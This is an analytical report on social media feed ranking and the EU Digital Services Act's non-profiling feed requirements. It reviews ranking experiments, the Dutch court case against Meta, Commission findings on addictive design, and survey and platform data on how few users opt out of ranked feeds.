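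The evidence for such cancelling is indirect, since nobody has measured how much the extra untrustworthy posts polarized people. The deactivation experiment also counts against it, because people who left Facebook stopped seeing both the uncivil and the untrustworthy posts, and their polarization hardly fell. There may have been little to cancel, so the targeting explanation has better support. A four-group trial could distinguish between the two explanations by giving people either a ranked or a chronological feed, each with or without a filter for hostile posts.

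The platform and the year may also matter. The X experiment took place in the months before an election, among partisans with political feeds, on a platform whose ranker promoted divisive posts. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the effect was smaller and not significant (0.015 s.d.) among people who had not used X in the two weeks before their feeds changed, so X users may account for more of the effect. Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* quotes a commentary in which Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warn that findings from one platform or year may not hold for another. The two experiments are also not fully independent, since Martin Saveski and Michael Bernstein worked on both.

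### Feeds whose goal the user chooses

In both experiments, researchers decided which posts people should see more or less of. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that designing algorithms to shift people's attitudes raises ethical and political questions, and say they want to make conflict constructive without suppressing it. The Diverse Approval ranker also relied on a language model's estimates of what average Republicans and Democrats would find valuable, which the team did not systematically validate.

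Users could set the goal themselves instead. On Bluesky, people build custom feeds with tools such as Skyfeed and Graze, which let them combine topics, keywords, emotional tone and authors. Popowski and colleagues report that some of these feeds have tens of thousands of users. They argue that custom feeds are not more widespread because people struggle to describe what they want. Someone may ask for "funny posts" without saying whether political satire counts, and then dislike the result.

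To help, the researchers built an interviewer based on a language model. It asks what the feed is for, which topics belong in it and what qualities the posts should have, then writes a detailed description. A model uses this description to discard irrelevant posts and score the rest. One participant asked for sports scores and news without naming a sport, and the feed built from that request was mostly about soccer. After the interviewer asked which leagues mattered, the feed focused on American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts.

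The researchers tested the method on 400 Americans recruited online. Everyone first wrote a short description of a feed they would like. About half then went through the interview, and the others wrote a second description with a list of things to consider. Each person rated the top 20 posts from both of their feeds without knowing which was which.

| Preference | Interview group | Written instructions group |
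|---|---|---|
| Preferred the second feed | 48% | 33% |
| No preference | 23% | 37% |
| Preferred the first feed | 29% | 28% |

People in the interview group liked 56% of the posts in the interview feed and 50% of those in their first feed. They also rated posts from both feeds more harshly than the other group did, perhaps because the questions had made them more critical. The interview took longer than writing a description, but they did not find it more demanding.

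These results show that a conversation helps people describe a feed, but not that the feed is better than an engagement-optimized or chronological one, because participants compared it only with their own first attempt. The session lasted about 40 minutes and used a fixed set of 20,000 Bluesky posts. The study did not measure political attitudes or whether anyone would use the feed for weeks. The experiments on hostile posts and prosocial rankers did measure attitudes, but they gave users no say in the ranking goal.

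Being specific also had drawbacks. Many of those who preferred their first feed found the interview feed repetitive. The interviewer did not know which posts were available, so it could lead people to ask for more than the collection contained. One participant who wanted posts about Star Wars got fewer of them after the interview, because the extra preferences diluted the original request.

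## What must large platforms offer in the EU, and does it work?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, the automated processing of personal data to predict a person's interests or behaviour. Most of the big social networks have added such a feed, but it is often hard to find, and on some platforms it is hardly usable. Facebook restores the ranked feed whenever someone reopens the app, except in the Netherlands, where a court ordered Meta to stop. YouTube's version has an empty home page.

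### The rules

The main duty is in Article 38, which requires very large platforms and search engines to provide at least one option without profiling for each of their recommender systems. One app usually contains several. Instagram has a home feed and a separate stream of short videos, Reels, while YouTube recommends videos on its home page and beside the video that is playing. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, designated Facebook, Instagram and YouTube as very large platforms in April 2023. They had four months to comply, and the new options began to appear that summer.

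The article does not prescribe what the alternative must contain, so a chronological feed is not required. A list of an online shop's bestsellers would qualify, as would a feed of generally popular videos, such as TikTok's, because neither depends on data about the individual visitor.

Under Article 27(3), a platform with several ranking options must let users select and change their preferred one at any time, using a control that is "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the app where the ranking happens. Article 25 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It also allows the Commission to issue guidelines on specific practices, such as making one choice more prominent or asking people again about something they have already decided.

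None of these articles explicitly requires a platform to remember the user's choice. The German civil rights organization GFF and three partners argued in their April 2025 *Complaint against Meta Platforms* that the wording implies this requirement. They reasoned that people normally "select" a setting once, and that a right to modify the selection "at any time" would be pointless if the app kept undoing it. They conceded that the DSA does not explicitly give users a right to make the other feed their default.

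The European Data Protection Board, the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, goes further in its draft *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, published for comment in September 2025. Under the draft, very large platforms should present the profiling and non-profiling options equally when someone first uses the service, and may profile people for recommendations only after they choose the profiling option. While the non-profiling option is on, the platform may not keep building a profile, even to prepare for the user's possible return to the personalized feed. This should also apply to people who switch back and forth during a day.

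Platforms currently start new users on the profiled feed and, as Sitra warned, can go on profiling them after they switch it off. If the board keeps its wording, the ranked feed would stop being the default and become one of two choices on a welcome screen, a much larger change than making the switch easier to find.

But the draft is not yet final. Although the consultation closed on October 31, 2025, the EDPB still lists the text as a consultation version. Google and Amazon were among those who commented. DOT Europe, which represents internet companies, complained that the draft risked "creating more uncertainty than clarity". The draft's legal weight is also limited, and the board acknowledges that interpreting the DSA is a job for the Commission, the national DSA authorities and the courts.

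The two bodies of law also overlap. Article 25 does not apply to manipulative designs that data protection law already covers, and the board's test for coverage is whether the design influences what happens to people's personal data. A button that steers someone back to a profiled feed arguably does so. A platform could therefore dispute which authority is responsible, as well as whether the design is manipulative.

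### What each platform provides

Sitra scored the major platforms on how easy it was to turn recommendations off. Campaign groups have since counted the steps it takes and checked whether the apps remember the choice. Chitra Mohanlal of Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organization, tested Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat for a 2025 study and summarizes it in *Investigation*. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based association of such groups, examined YouTube in February 2026 for its *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026).

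| Platform | Steps to reach the option | Does the choice last? | What the user gives up | Sitra's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | A setting, or a long press on a video | Yes | Videos matched to their own interests | 4 out of 5 |
| Facebook | Four on a phone, three on a computer (March 2025) | No, except in the Netherlands since January 2026 | Recommended posts from strangers | 3 out of 5 |
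| Instagram | Two | No, except in the Netherlands since January 2026 | Recommended posts from strangers | 3 out of 5 |
| X | One | Users cannot make it the default | Recommended posts from strangers | 3 out of 5 |
| YouTube | Five in a browser, seven in the Android app | Yes, but the home page keeps offering to undo it | Watch history and all recommendations on the home page | 2 out of 5 |
| Snapchat | A setting on a separate page | Yes | A usable feed, in Sitra's judgment | 1 out of 5 |

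Bits of Freedom and EDRi want stricter enforcement, and Bits of Freedom later sued Meta, so they had reasons to look for faults. But anyone can easily check the number of taps, and the complaints include screenshots of every step. Sitra, which had no legal case to win, reached a similar ranking.

All the social media platforms in Mohanlal's study formally met Article 38, since each had an alternative feed somewhere, but some of these feeds were hard to find or recognise. On TikTok, users had to know to press and hold a video to open the relevant menu. Facebook put its chronological feed behind a menu item labelled "Feeds", without explaining how it differed. According to GFF and its partners, users could work out the difference only from the small print showing when each post appeared. The groups checked Facebook three times between February 2024 and March 2025. Between the last two checks,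 Meta's only change was to move the "Feeds" box from the bottom of the menu to the top.

Ease of use and quality do not always go together. TikTok scores well on ease of use because its setting stays off, but Sitra thought the popular videos it then shows were not very useful. Facebook's alternative contains what people follow, but outside the Netherlands it disappears when the app closes. Judging by the 2020 experiment, it may also contain more from untrustworthy sources. The DSA regulates in detail how users reach the alternative feed but has almost no rules on its quality.

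LinkedIn came closest to managing both, and Sitra gave it five out of five. A menu at the top of its feed lets users choose between "Most relevant first" and "Most recent first", for one visit or permanently. Both complaints cite it as a model. LinkedIn's menu shows that a very large platform can offer a lasting, visible switch, so the remaining obstacles are more likely to be commercial than technical. GFF and EDRi argue that companies have a reason to make leaving the ranked feed tiresome, because users who spend more time on it see more advertisements.

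### YouTube's empty home page

EDRi filed its complaint with the Belgian telecoms regulator, BIPT, in March 2026. It mainly objects that YouTube has no separate switch for recommendations without profiling. Users have to turn off YouTube History, which lists the videos they have watched so they can find them again. In the settings, YouTube tells users that this may affect recommendations, but not that it ends the profiling behind them. YouTube also doesn't mention there, or on the screens for new accounts, that users can get recommendations without profiling.

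Google's wording discourages people from turning the history off. The company warns that they may lose personalized features across its other services, and it describes the setting as "paused", which makes the choice sound temporary. Those who turn it off see a blank home page with a prominent invitation to turn the history back on. Returning to the profiled feed takes two clicks, compared with five or seven to leave it.

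EDRi's strongest legal point is that Article 38 requires an option without profiling "for each" recommender system. YouTube's home page has a recommender system, but users who refuse profiling get no recommendations there. YouTube still suggests videos next to the one they are watching, and EDRi presumes that these suggestions do not use profiling. If so, Google already has a recommender of the required kind and has chosen not to use it on the page where most visits begin.

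Google could argue that YouTube's subscriptions page is already an alternative. It is easy to reach on a phone, and Sitra treated it as the closest thing YouTube has to an off switch. But it is a separate page rather than another version of the home page, and Sitra noted that the recommender still chooses what follows each video.

EDRi (2026) asks the regulator to order a genuine replacement feed that users can reach from the front page or the first level of the menu, independent of their watch history. It also wants an end to the reminders, and fines large enough to deter. For the home page, EDRi suggests the most-watched videos of the past hour, day or week. TikTok provides something similar, so YouTube could satisfy the complaint and still leave people with a feed they would soon abandon. EDRi's other example is PeerTube, an open-source video service that lets users choose between the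 newest, most popular and most liked videos.

### Bits of Freedom v Meta

The Irish complaint against Meta and the Dutch lawsuit grew out of the same objection, that Meta did not respect a user's choice of a chronological feed. Bits of Freedom had demanded that it do so, Meta refused, and talks failed. With parliamentary elections due in the Netherlands in October 2025, the organization asked the District Court of Amsterdam for an urgent order.

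Its main argument was that Facebook and Instagram discarded users' choices. Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* reports that the organization told the court both apps returned to the profiled feed at the start of every session, and even when people moved between sections. The organization also argued that the chronological feed had a different interface that lacked essential functions, which penalized people for choosing it.

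The court ruled for Bits of Freedom on October 2, 2025. It found that the option of a non-profiled feed was not directly and easily accessible on Instagram's Android home page, in Instagram's Reels, or on Facebook's home page and Reels. It held that moving between sections of an app does not mean a user has decided to return to a profiled feed. Having to choose again each time "leads to choice fatigue", the judges wrote, and infringes users' autonomy. *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right* (Golunova, 2025) reports that the court classed the resetting feed as a manipulative design under Article 25.

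The court gave Meta two weeks to make users' choice of feed persist, for Dutch users only, or pay €100,000 a day up to €5 million. The judges said that for the switch to be "directly and easily accessible", it should be as easy to find as the one Facebook and Instagram already had in their comment sections.

Meta did not defend the design itself. It argued that any order should expire after the elections, because the urgency would then be over, and that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. The elections were only weeks away, so accepting both arguments would have meant no change at all. Fabbri takes this as a sign that Meta did not intend to comply, but lawyers often make incompatible arguments, so that inference is uncertain. Meta's estimate of the work was wrong. It released the redesign on January 6, 2026, about three months after the ruling, which was half the minimum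 time it had claimed to need but six days past an extended deadline of December 31.

About 4% of users still had the old interface in mid-March, which Meta attributed to bugs and other technical problems that it was still fixing. Bits of Freedom says it asked whether the group could be smaller or the delay shorter and received no sensible answer. Checking was also difficult because Meta often shows different versions of the same screen to different people to see which performs better. A tester who saw the old design could not tell whether it was an experiment, a fault or a refusal to comply.

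Meta appealed in January but withdrew most of its objections a day before the hearing, leaving only procedural ones, chiefly that the case had not been urgent. On March 10, 2026, the appeal court upheld the ruling and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach the new maximum after 100 days instead of 50, and further delay would add no penalty. Even the higher maximum is small for Meta, whose 2025 revenue of about $201 billion works out to roughly €10 million every half hour.

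In May, Bits of Freedom reported that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which checks whether lower courts applied the law correctly but does not re-examine the facts. Fabbri thinks a ruling for Bits of Freedom could influence how the rest of the EU applies Articles 27 and 38, while a ruling for Meta might let it bring back the old design in the Netherlands.

By late August, Meta appeared to comply with all the court's orders, according to Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's", 2026). The organization had tested the apps for months with help from users and technical experts. The Supreme Court case was still pending, and the two sides were discussing whether Meta had carried out every order on time.

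A court can enforce these rules, but a specialist organization needed a lawsuit, an appeal and months of testing to get one company to save users' choice of setting in one country. Users in Belgium and Germany have the same rights under the same law but did not get the redesign.

### Why the Commission has not described an acceptable switch

Meta told the Dutch court that the matter belonged to the Commission and other European regulators, not to national judges. Fabbri calls this legally unsound because the DSA also allows private lawsuits. Yet the Commission had published neither an official interpretation of Article 27(3) nor examples of a compliant design. The Amsterdam judges were the first in the EU to decide the question.

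Fabbri offers several explanations, which are inferences, not statements by the Commission. One is political caution, since the Trump administration has pressed the EU over its digital laws. But the Commission has imposed large fines on Apple and Meta under another law, the Digital Markets Act, so fear of American retaliation cannot be the only reason.

A better-supported explanation is that the Commission does not yet know enough. In August 2025 it invited bids to model how people interact with recommender systems on very large platforms and to find out how often users adjust their recommendations, including by switching to the non-profiling option. A regulator without this information would struggle to explain why a switch should sit in one place and not another, or to defend its design in court against companies that know far more about how people use their apps.

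Fabbri therefore suspects that the Commission prefers to react. It can tell a company that its design breaks the law and wait for a new one, without committing to a design of its own. This avoids an argument over technical details, but it leaves companies to guess what is required and lets them benefit from the delay. The data protection board's draft provides some of the missing guidance, though the board says that interpreting the DSA is not its role.

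### Preliminary findings on addictive design

The Commission has been more active on the ranked feed itself. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's design breaches the DSA (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the "highly personalised" recommender. In its view, a constant supply of new videos rewards people for scrolling and can put them on "autopilot". The Commission also said TikTok had ignored warning signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it.

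These cases rest on Articles 34 and 35, not Article 38. Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and to take reasonable and effective measures against them, as Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* Article 38 lets users opt out of the ranked feed but leaves the feed itself unchanged, while Articles 34 and 35 could force a platform to change it for everyone, including users who never touch their settings.

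The Commission considered TikTok's screen-time tools ineffective because people can easily dismiss them, and parental controls ineffective because parents need time and skill to set them up. By extension, this criticism also applies to the opt-out, since a non-profiling feed several menus deep takes time and skill to turn on. The Commission wants TikTok to change its basic design, for example by switching off endless scrolling after a while, adding effective breaks and adapting the recommender.

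On July 10, 2026, the European Commission reached similar preliminary conclusions about Instagram and Facebook. According to *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta should turn off autoplay and endless scrolling by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented".

The Commission did not define that phrase. Lowering the weight of comments would arguably make a feed less engagement-oriented, but the feed would still rank every post by predicted engagement. Under a stricter reading, the feed would have to use other signals, such as what users say they value. Neither change would necessarily reduce the time people spend on a platform. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, time spent on X rose.

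In a third set of findings, issued on November 6, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the "rabbit hole effect" of its "For You" feed. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes the concern that the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of it they get, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. In July the Commission had also issued preliminary findings about how TikTok protects minors. It is still conducting a similar investigation into rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram.

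TikTok rejects the findings. In February a spokesperson called them a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). In November the company called the rabbit-hole findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). Meta has the right to examine the Commission's files and reply in writing.

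The legal basis is also open to challenge. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), a commentary on the Meta case, calls it "contestable" and argues that the announcement makes more sense as strategy and symbolism. Because the DSA does not mention endless scrolling, the Commission has to show that the feature creates a serious risk to health and that the company's existing measures fall short. The switch-off experiments only partly support that case. Facebook users spent a fifth less time there without ranking, which shows that ranking holds their attention, but longer use is not necessarily compulsive. The experiments also did not test autoplay or endless scrolling.

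All these findings were still preliminary in November 2026. Before it can issue a final decision on Meta, the Commission must consider the company's reply and consult the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators. A case can also end in a settlement. For example, the Commission accepted Meta's promises to simplify how users report illegal content and contest moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). A final decision against a company can carry a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, that would be about $12 billion based on the 2025 revenue reported in NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026), roughly a thousand times the maximum penalty in the Dutch case.

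## How many people use the opt-out?

Few people seem to use the non-profiling option, although many tell pollsters they dislike profiling. In a poll in three EU countries, 61% of respondents wanted platforms to stop profiling users by default. In a survey in six countries, about 19% said they would choose a non-personalized feed. By LinkedIn's own count, fewer than 2 in 1,000 of its EU users changed the relevant setting in half a year. Part of this gap is real, and part comes from the questions, because wanting a rule, knowing about an option, intending to use it and using it are different things.

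### Wanting profiling switched off

The most quoted figure comes from People v. Big Tech's *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender*, which reports a spring 2024 YouGov survey of 4,182 adults. People v. Big Tech, a network of campaign groups, commissioned the poll with two partner organizations. Of those surveyed, 61% wanted social media companies to stop using "behavioural profiling by default", 9% opposed the idea, and 30% took neither side.

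The headline refers to EU citizens, but YouGov polled only France, Germany and Ireland and gave each country equal weight. Support was 77% in Ireland, so it must have averaged about 53% in France and Germany, which together have nearly 30 times as many people. Weighting by population would lower the overall figure to about 54%.

The wording probably raised support too. The poll defined behavioural profiling as monitoring what people read, watch and do across the internet "to keep you longer on the platform". The alternative was a feed based on content "that users themselves decide they want to see". Hardly anyone would object to that, but it does not describe the feeds that platforms actually provide, such as TikTok's page of generally popular videos.

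Respondents were also judging what companies should do by default, which would require no effort from them. The poll is therefore reasonable evidence that people in these countries would accept a change of default, but weak evidence that they would change a setting themselves.

### Knowing about the right

Most Europeans surveyed in 2025 had not heard of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the law that created the opt-out. CEDMO's *Low Awareness of the Digital Services Act (DSA) Across Europe* reports on a survey of 25,024 people in nine EU countries that Ipsos conducted in June and July 2025 for a project led by Charles University in Prague. After a brief description of the DSA, about a fifth said they had heard of it. The share was highest in Hungary (28%), Finland (24%) and Germany (23%). Only 17% of all respondents felt they had enough information about the law.

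The true share who had heard of the law may be below a fifth, because people sometimes claim to recognise a law that an interviewer has just described. Other answers in the same survey were unreliable too. When asked to pick their country's DSA regulator from a list, 47% of respondents chose correctly, more than twice the share who said they had heard of the law, so many of them must have guessed.

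Knowing about the law is also different from knowing about the opt-out. CEDMO's analysts attribute Hungary's lead to a public dispute over how the government implemented the DSA, which would have taught people little about feed settings. And a TikTok user can find the switch in a menu without having heard of Article 38.

Dutch research has the same gap. The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), which enforces the DSA there, surveyed 1,816 people aged 16 and over who used online platforms for at least an hour a week. It asked them to judge seven statements about the law as true or false, none of which concerned the choice of feed. ACM's *Consumenten en de Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that 74% knew that platforms must label advertising, but only 21% knew that a platform must warn people before blocking their account.

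The omission matters because algorithms were one of the respondents' main complaints. In the survey, 29% said they felt a platform had misled them into certain choices, for example through algorithms that decide what they see, and 11% had felt this on Facebook. After these studies, the regulator launched a campaign to teach people their rights. The three campaign topics listed in ACM's *Many users are unfamiliar with their rights on online platforms* are illegal content, blocked accounts and unclear advertising, which leaves out the right to a feed without profiling.

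### Saying they would switch

The best evidence on intentions comes from *Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024), which surveyed 6,217 people in Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States about which kind of feed they would choose.

| Preferred feed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Recommendations based on what they had watched or read | 37.8% |
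| Recommendations based on the choices of similar users | 18.1% |
| Content in random order | 19.4% |
| Don't know | 24.7% |

Excluding the people who did not know raises the share for the non-personalized feed to 25.7%. The share varied little when the researchers asked about each service people used, from 16.1% for Kwai, a video app, to 20.9% for Facebook.

These numbers could be too low, because no major platform offers a random feed and a chronological feed of followed accounts would probably attract more people. They could also be too high, because respondents didn't have to give up a personalized feed to choose an answer. The survey also ran in October and November 2022, before platforms had introduced their non-profiling options, and Germany was the only EU country in it.

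The researchers then looked for traits that predicted the choice, using the 4,456 people who had answered all the necessary questions. They reported odds ratios, which show how the odds of choosing the random feed change when a trait rises by one unit. A probability of 25.7% corresponds to odds of 0.257 / 0.743 ≈ 0.35. The last column of the table converts each ratio into a rough percentage for someone who would otherwise have had the average chance of choosing that feed.

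| Difference between two otherwise similar people | Odds multiplied by | Chance of choosing the random feed |
|---|---|---|
| One point more favourable to recommendations (5-point scale) | 0.43 | 13% |
| One point more trusting of social media (5-point scale) | 0.85 | 23% |
| One more day of use a week | 0.94 | 25% |
| One point more aware that algorithms select posts (5-point scale) | 1.17 | 29% |
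| One point more worried about privacy (5-point scale) | 1.20 | 29% |
| Ten years older | 1.22 | 30% |

How people feel about recommendations matters far more to whether they opt out than how much they know about them. People who like recommendations are less likely to opt out, according to the odds ratio and the paper's discussion, although one sentence in the paper says the opposite. The researchers argue that more transparency would lead more people to choose the non-personalized feed, but if the association with awareness is causal, a one-point increase in awareness would raise that share by only about three percentage points. Believing that social media is risky for health or democracy made no detectable difference.

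Germans were the most likely to opt out, at roughly 36% of those who expressed a preference, and Brazilians the least, at roughly 21%, according to the model's estimates. The difference is plausible given Germany's long tradition of strict privacy law, which the researchers point to, but its size is uncertain. The margin of error printed for Germany does not contain the estimate, which must be a mistake.

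### Using the settings

*Consumer experiences with DSA-related settings and handling problematic content* summarizes an online survey by WIK, a research institute that specializes in communications markets, of 3,252 people in Germany aged 16 to 90. Some users did not know about certain options, while others adjusted their settings as a matter of principle. Using settings to control advertising and content was common, but many people abandoned the process when they expected far-reaching consequences. Google warns of such consequences when users turn off their YouTube history. The summary gives no figures for any of these groups and does not report separately on the non-profiling option.

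Platforms can measure opt-out use directly. Signatories to the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation are supposed to report how often people use the settings that control recommendations. They handled this measure very differently in their reports for the second half of 2025.

| Platform | What it counted in the EU, July to December 2025 | Use of the non-profiling option |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 78,763 members used the "preferred feed view" setting, 205,096 times | Counted, in both directions |
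| TikTok | 4.2 million users filtered out words or hashtags; 61.2 million "not interested" responses; 3.2 million feed refreshes | Not counted |
| Facebook | Nothing | Not reported |

LinkedIn's setting changes the default order of the feed, in either direction. The company doesn't give its total membership alongside these figures, but as a very large platform it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At most 0.18% of its users (78,763 / 45,000,000) changed or revisited the setting during those six months. The true share is probably lower, because more people use a service at some point in half a year than in any one month.

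The Dutch figures provide a rough check. In ACM's survey, 34.5% of platform users used LinkedIn. If 13 million Dutch people use platforms at least an hour a week, about 4.5 million of them use LinkedIn. The 12,020 Dutch members who used the setting would be about 0.27% of that group.

These percentages are the share of people who used the setting in one half-year, not the share who had a chronological feed. They include someone who tried the chronological feed for an afternoon but leave out someone who switched in 2023 and never touched the setting again. Members used the setting 2.6 times each on average, so many probably switched and then switched back.

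LinkedIn introduced the setting in August 2023, about five half-years before the end of 2025. If 78,763 different people had switched in each half-year and none had returned, the total would be about 394,000, or at most 0.9% of EU users. More people may have tried the option when it was new, but assuming that nobody returned probably overstates the total.

LinkedIn's count also seems to leave out the menu at the top of the feed, which changes the order for the current visit only. People who occasionally want newest-first order may use that menu instead of the setting. Use can be much higher where the chronological feed is a tab beside the ranked one, as on X. Among frequent X users in the 2023 experiment, 24% were using the chronological feed when the experiment began.

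TikTok's *Report March 2026* (2026) explains that European users can turn personalization off but doesn't give the number who do. It counts only ways of adjusting the personalized feed. Even these counts are hard to interpret, because the report labels the 61.2 million as users in a column heading and as clicks in a note. If they are users, the 4.2 million who filtered words or hashtags were at most 7% of the total. That would be many times LinkedIn's share, though the platforms are too different for a close comparison. Pressing "not interested" gives the recommender more information about the person, while turning personalization off stops the recommender from using it.

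Meta left the figure out of its report on Facebook because of "technical limitations in attribution and aggregation", and said it would consider including it later. The company recorded how long people used each kind of feed in 2020, so it can measure this, though breaking the figure down by country may take some work. Platforms could also publish the number in the yearly risk assessments and audit reports that the DSA requires, where it would be relevant because an off switch that hardly anyone uses cannot do much to reduce the risks of the ranked feed.

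The European Commission's tender of August 2025, which Fabbri describes, was meant to fill this gap. In the notice, *User observations on usage of recommender systems*, the Commission asks for surveys and direct observation of a representative panel of users, covering social media feeds and other recommendations, such as product listings. It valued the contract at €250,000. It also wants to use the results to run more experiments with automated accounts, which need realistic information about how people behave.

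### A funnel for 1,000 users

Many people may want another feed even if few use one, because they can drop out at several points along the way. The example below follows 1,000 users through four steps. Only the first rate was measured directly.

| Step | Rate | Source of the rate | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would choose a non-personalized feed | 19.4% | Measured in six countries in 2022 | 194 |
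| Know that their platform has one | 20% | Assumed, using the share who have heard of the DSA | 39 |
| Find it and turn it on | 50% | Assumed | 19 |
| Still use it some weeks later | 50% | Assumed | 10 |

In this example, 1% of users end up with the non-profiling feed, although almost a fifth would choose it. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If 60% of interested people knew about the option, 29 people would end up with it instead of 10. If a platform asked everyone to choose on a welcome screen, as the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines propose, nobody would need to already know about the option or look for it. Even if half of those who chose the non-profiling feed later switched back, 97 people would still be using it.

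The upper figure of 194 is not a strict limit either. Another 247 of the 1,000 would have answered "don't know", and some of them might accept a non-profiling feed if a platform presented it as an equal choice.

LinkedIn's switch is visible and lasting, so the last two rates in the funnel should be well above 50% there. If both were 90%, the funnel would leave 31 people in 1,000, but the generous estimate for LinkedIn is at most 9. Either far fewer LinkedIn members want a chronological feed than the survey suggests, or far fewer than 20% know about the setting. Many people visit LinkedIn only occasionally, as it is a professional network, so this may not hold for Facebook or TikTok. Still, the LinkedIn result is a reason to doubt that a better button alone would raise uptake much.

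### The Dutch redesign as a natural experiment

Meta's court-ordered redesign in the Netherlands could test this. Since January 6, 2026, Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram have had an easier switch that keeps their choice, while users in neighbouring countries have kept the old design. Researchers call this a natural experiment, because something outside their control changes conditions for one group but not for a similar one, much as random assignment would.

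Comparing Dutch and Belgian users after the change would not be enough, because the two groups may have differed beforehand. LinkedIn's data suggest they did, since the Netherlands has about 4% of the EU's population but had 15% of the members who used LinkedIn's setting in late 2025. LinkedIn may be more popular there, or news of the court case that autumn may have made Dutch people more interested in changing their feeds.

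Researchers can allow for this by comparing the changes in each country. In an invented example, the share of users on the non-profiling feed rises from 2% to 6% in the Netherlands and from 1% to 1.5% in Belgium.

effect of the redesign = (6 − 2) − (1.5 − 1) = 3.5 percentage points

The calculation assumes that uptake would have risen by half a point in both countries without the redesign. This is questionable because Dutch newspapers had more reason to cover the case than Belgian ones. Dutch-speaking Belgians would be a better comparison group than Belgians in general, because they can read the same news.

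The redesign also created a comparison within the Netherlands, between users with the new interface and the 4% who still had the old one in mid-March. Both groups followed the same news. In ACM's survey, 69.7% of Dutch platform users used Facebook. If 13 million people use platforms regularly, 4% of Facebook's Dutch users would be about 360,000 people, more than enough to detect a difference of a fraction of a percentage point.

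If Meta had chosen these people at random, they would be a holdout group and the comparison would be a true experiment. But Meta blamed bugs and other technical problems, so these people may have had older phones or unusual accounts. Researchers could check whether the two groups already differed by comparing how they used the apps before January 6.

Usage data could also help estimate how a non-profiling feed affects people who choose it. The earlier experiments could not measure this, because participants in the 2020 experiment, for example, got a chronological feed whether or not they wanted one. Suppose the redesign raises uptake by 3.5 percentage points and lowers average time on Facebook by 0.21 minutes a day across all Dutch users. If the redesign affected only the people it led to switch, their time fell by an average of 0.21 / 0.035 = 6 minutes a day.

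The study would need three daily counts for each country: how many people have the non-profiling feed on, how many turned it on that day and how many turned it off. The report in which Meta left out Facebook's figures covers only the months before the redesign. Technical limitations would be a weaker excuse for leaving out later figures for the Netherlands, where Meta has to store each user's choice to comply with the court's order.

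## Why do most people stay with the ranked feed?

Many people stay with the ranked feed because they like it well enough, and many others because it is what appears when they open the app. In the six-country survey, 56% of respondents preferred a personalized feed and 19% a non-personalized one. Preference could therefore explain why most people never switch, but not why fewer than 1% of LinkedIn's EU users seem to have done so. Defaults and awkward menus explain that gap better. Good experiments also support two other explanations, weak self-control and the fact that everyone else is there, but those experiments measured how long people use social media and what it would take to make them leave, not which feed they choose.

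### Evidence that people prefer ranking

The best evidence that people prefer the ranked feed comes from the platforms' own tests. In February 2018, a Facebook researcher turned off almost all News Feed ranking for 0.05% of users, roughly a million people. *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) describes the results, using documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. According to the passages quoted in Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021), engagement dropped significantly and people hid 50% more posts. They saw more from groups and twice as many posts from public pages they did not follow, often because a friend had commented there. Facebook normally showed such posts to far fewer people because users kept complaining about their quality.

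The increase in hidden posts is fairly good evidence that the unranked feed contained more posts people did not want. It is weaker evidence of how much they minded, because they now had to do by hand the sorting that ranking had done for them.

Users with the 2018 test feed also spent more time scrolling and saw more advertisements, so Facebook earned more from them. The researcher thought they were searching for something interesting. In the 2020 experiment, people with a chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook. The two tests removed different things, and the 2018 feed still included pages that users did not follow. The increase reported in 2018 was also in time spent scrolling the News Feed, not total time on Facebook. Techdirt raises the possibility that a short test catches people while they are still searching and misses the point at which they give up.

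Another leaked document from that spring, a presentation called "Is Ranking Good?", reported that usage and engagement fell immediately wherever Facebook disabled ranking. Its author, a Facebook employee, called the evidence in favour of ranking "extensive, and nearly universal", according to Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*.

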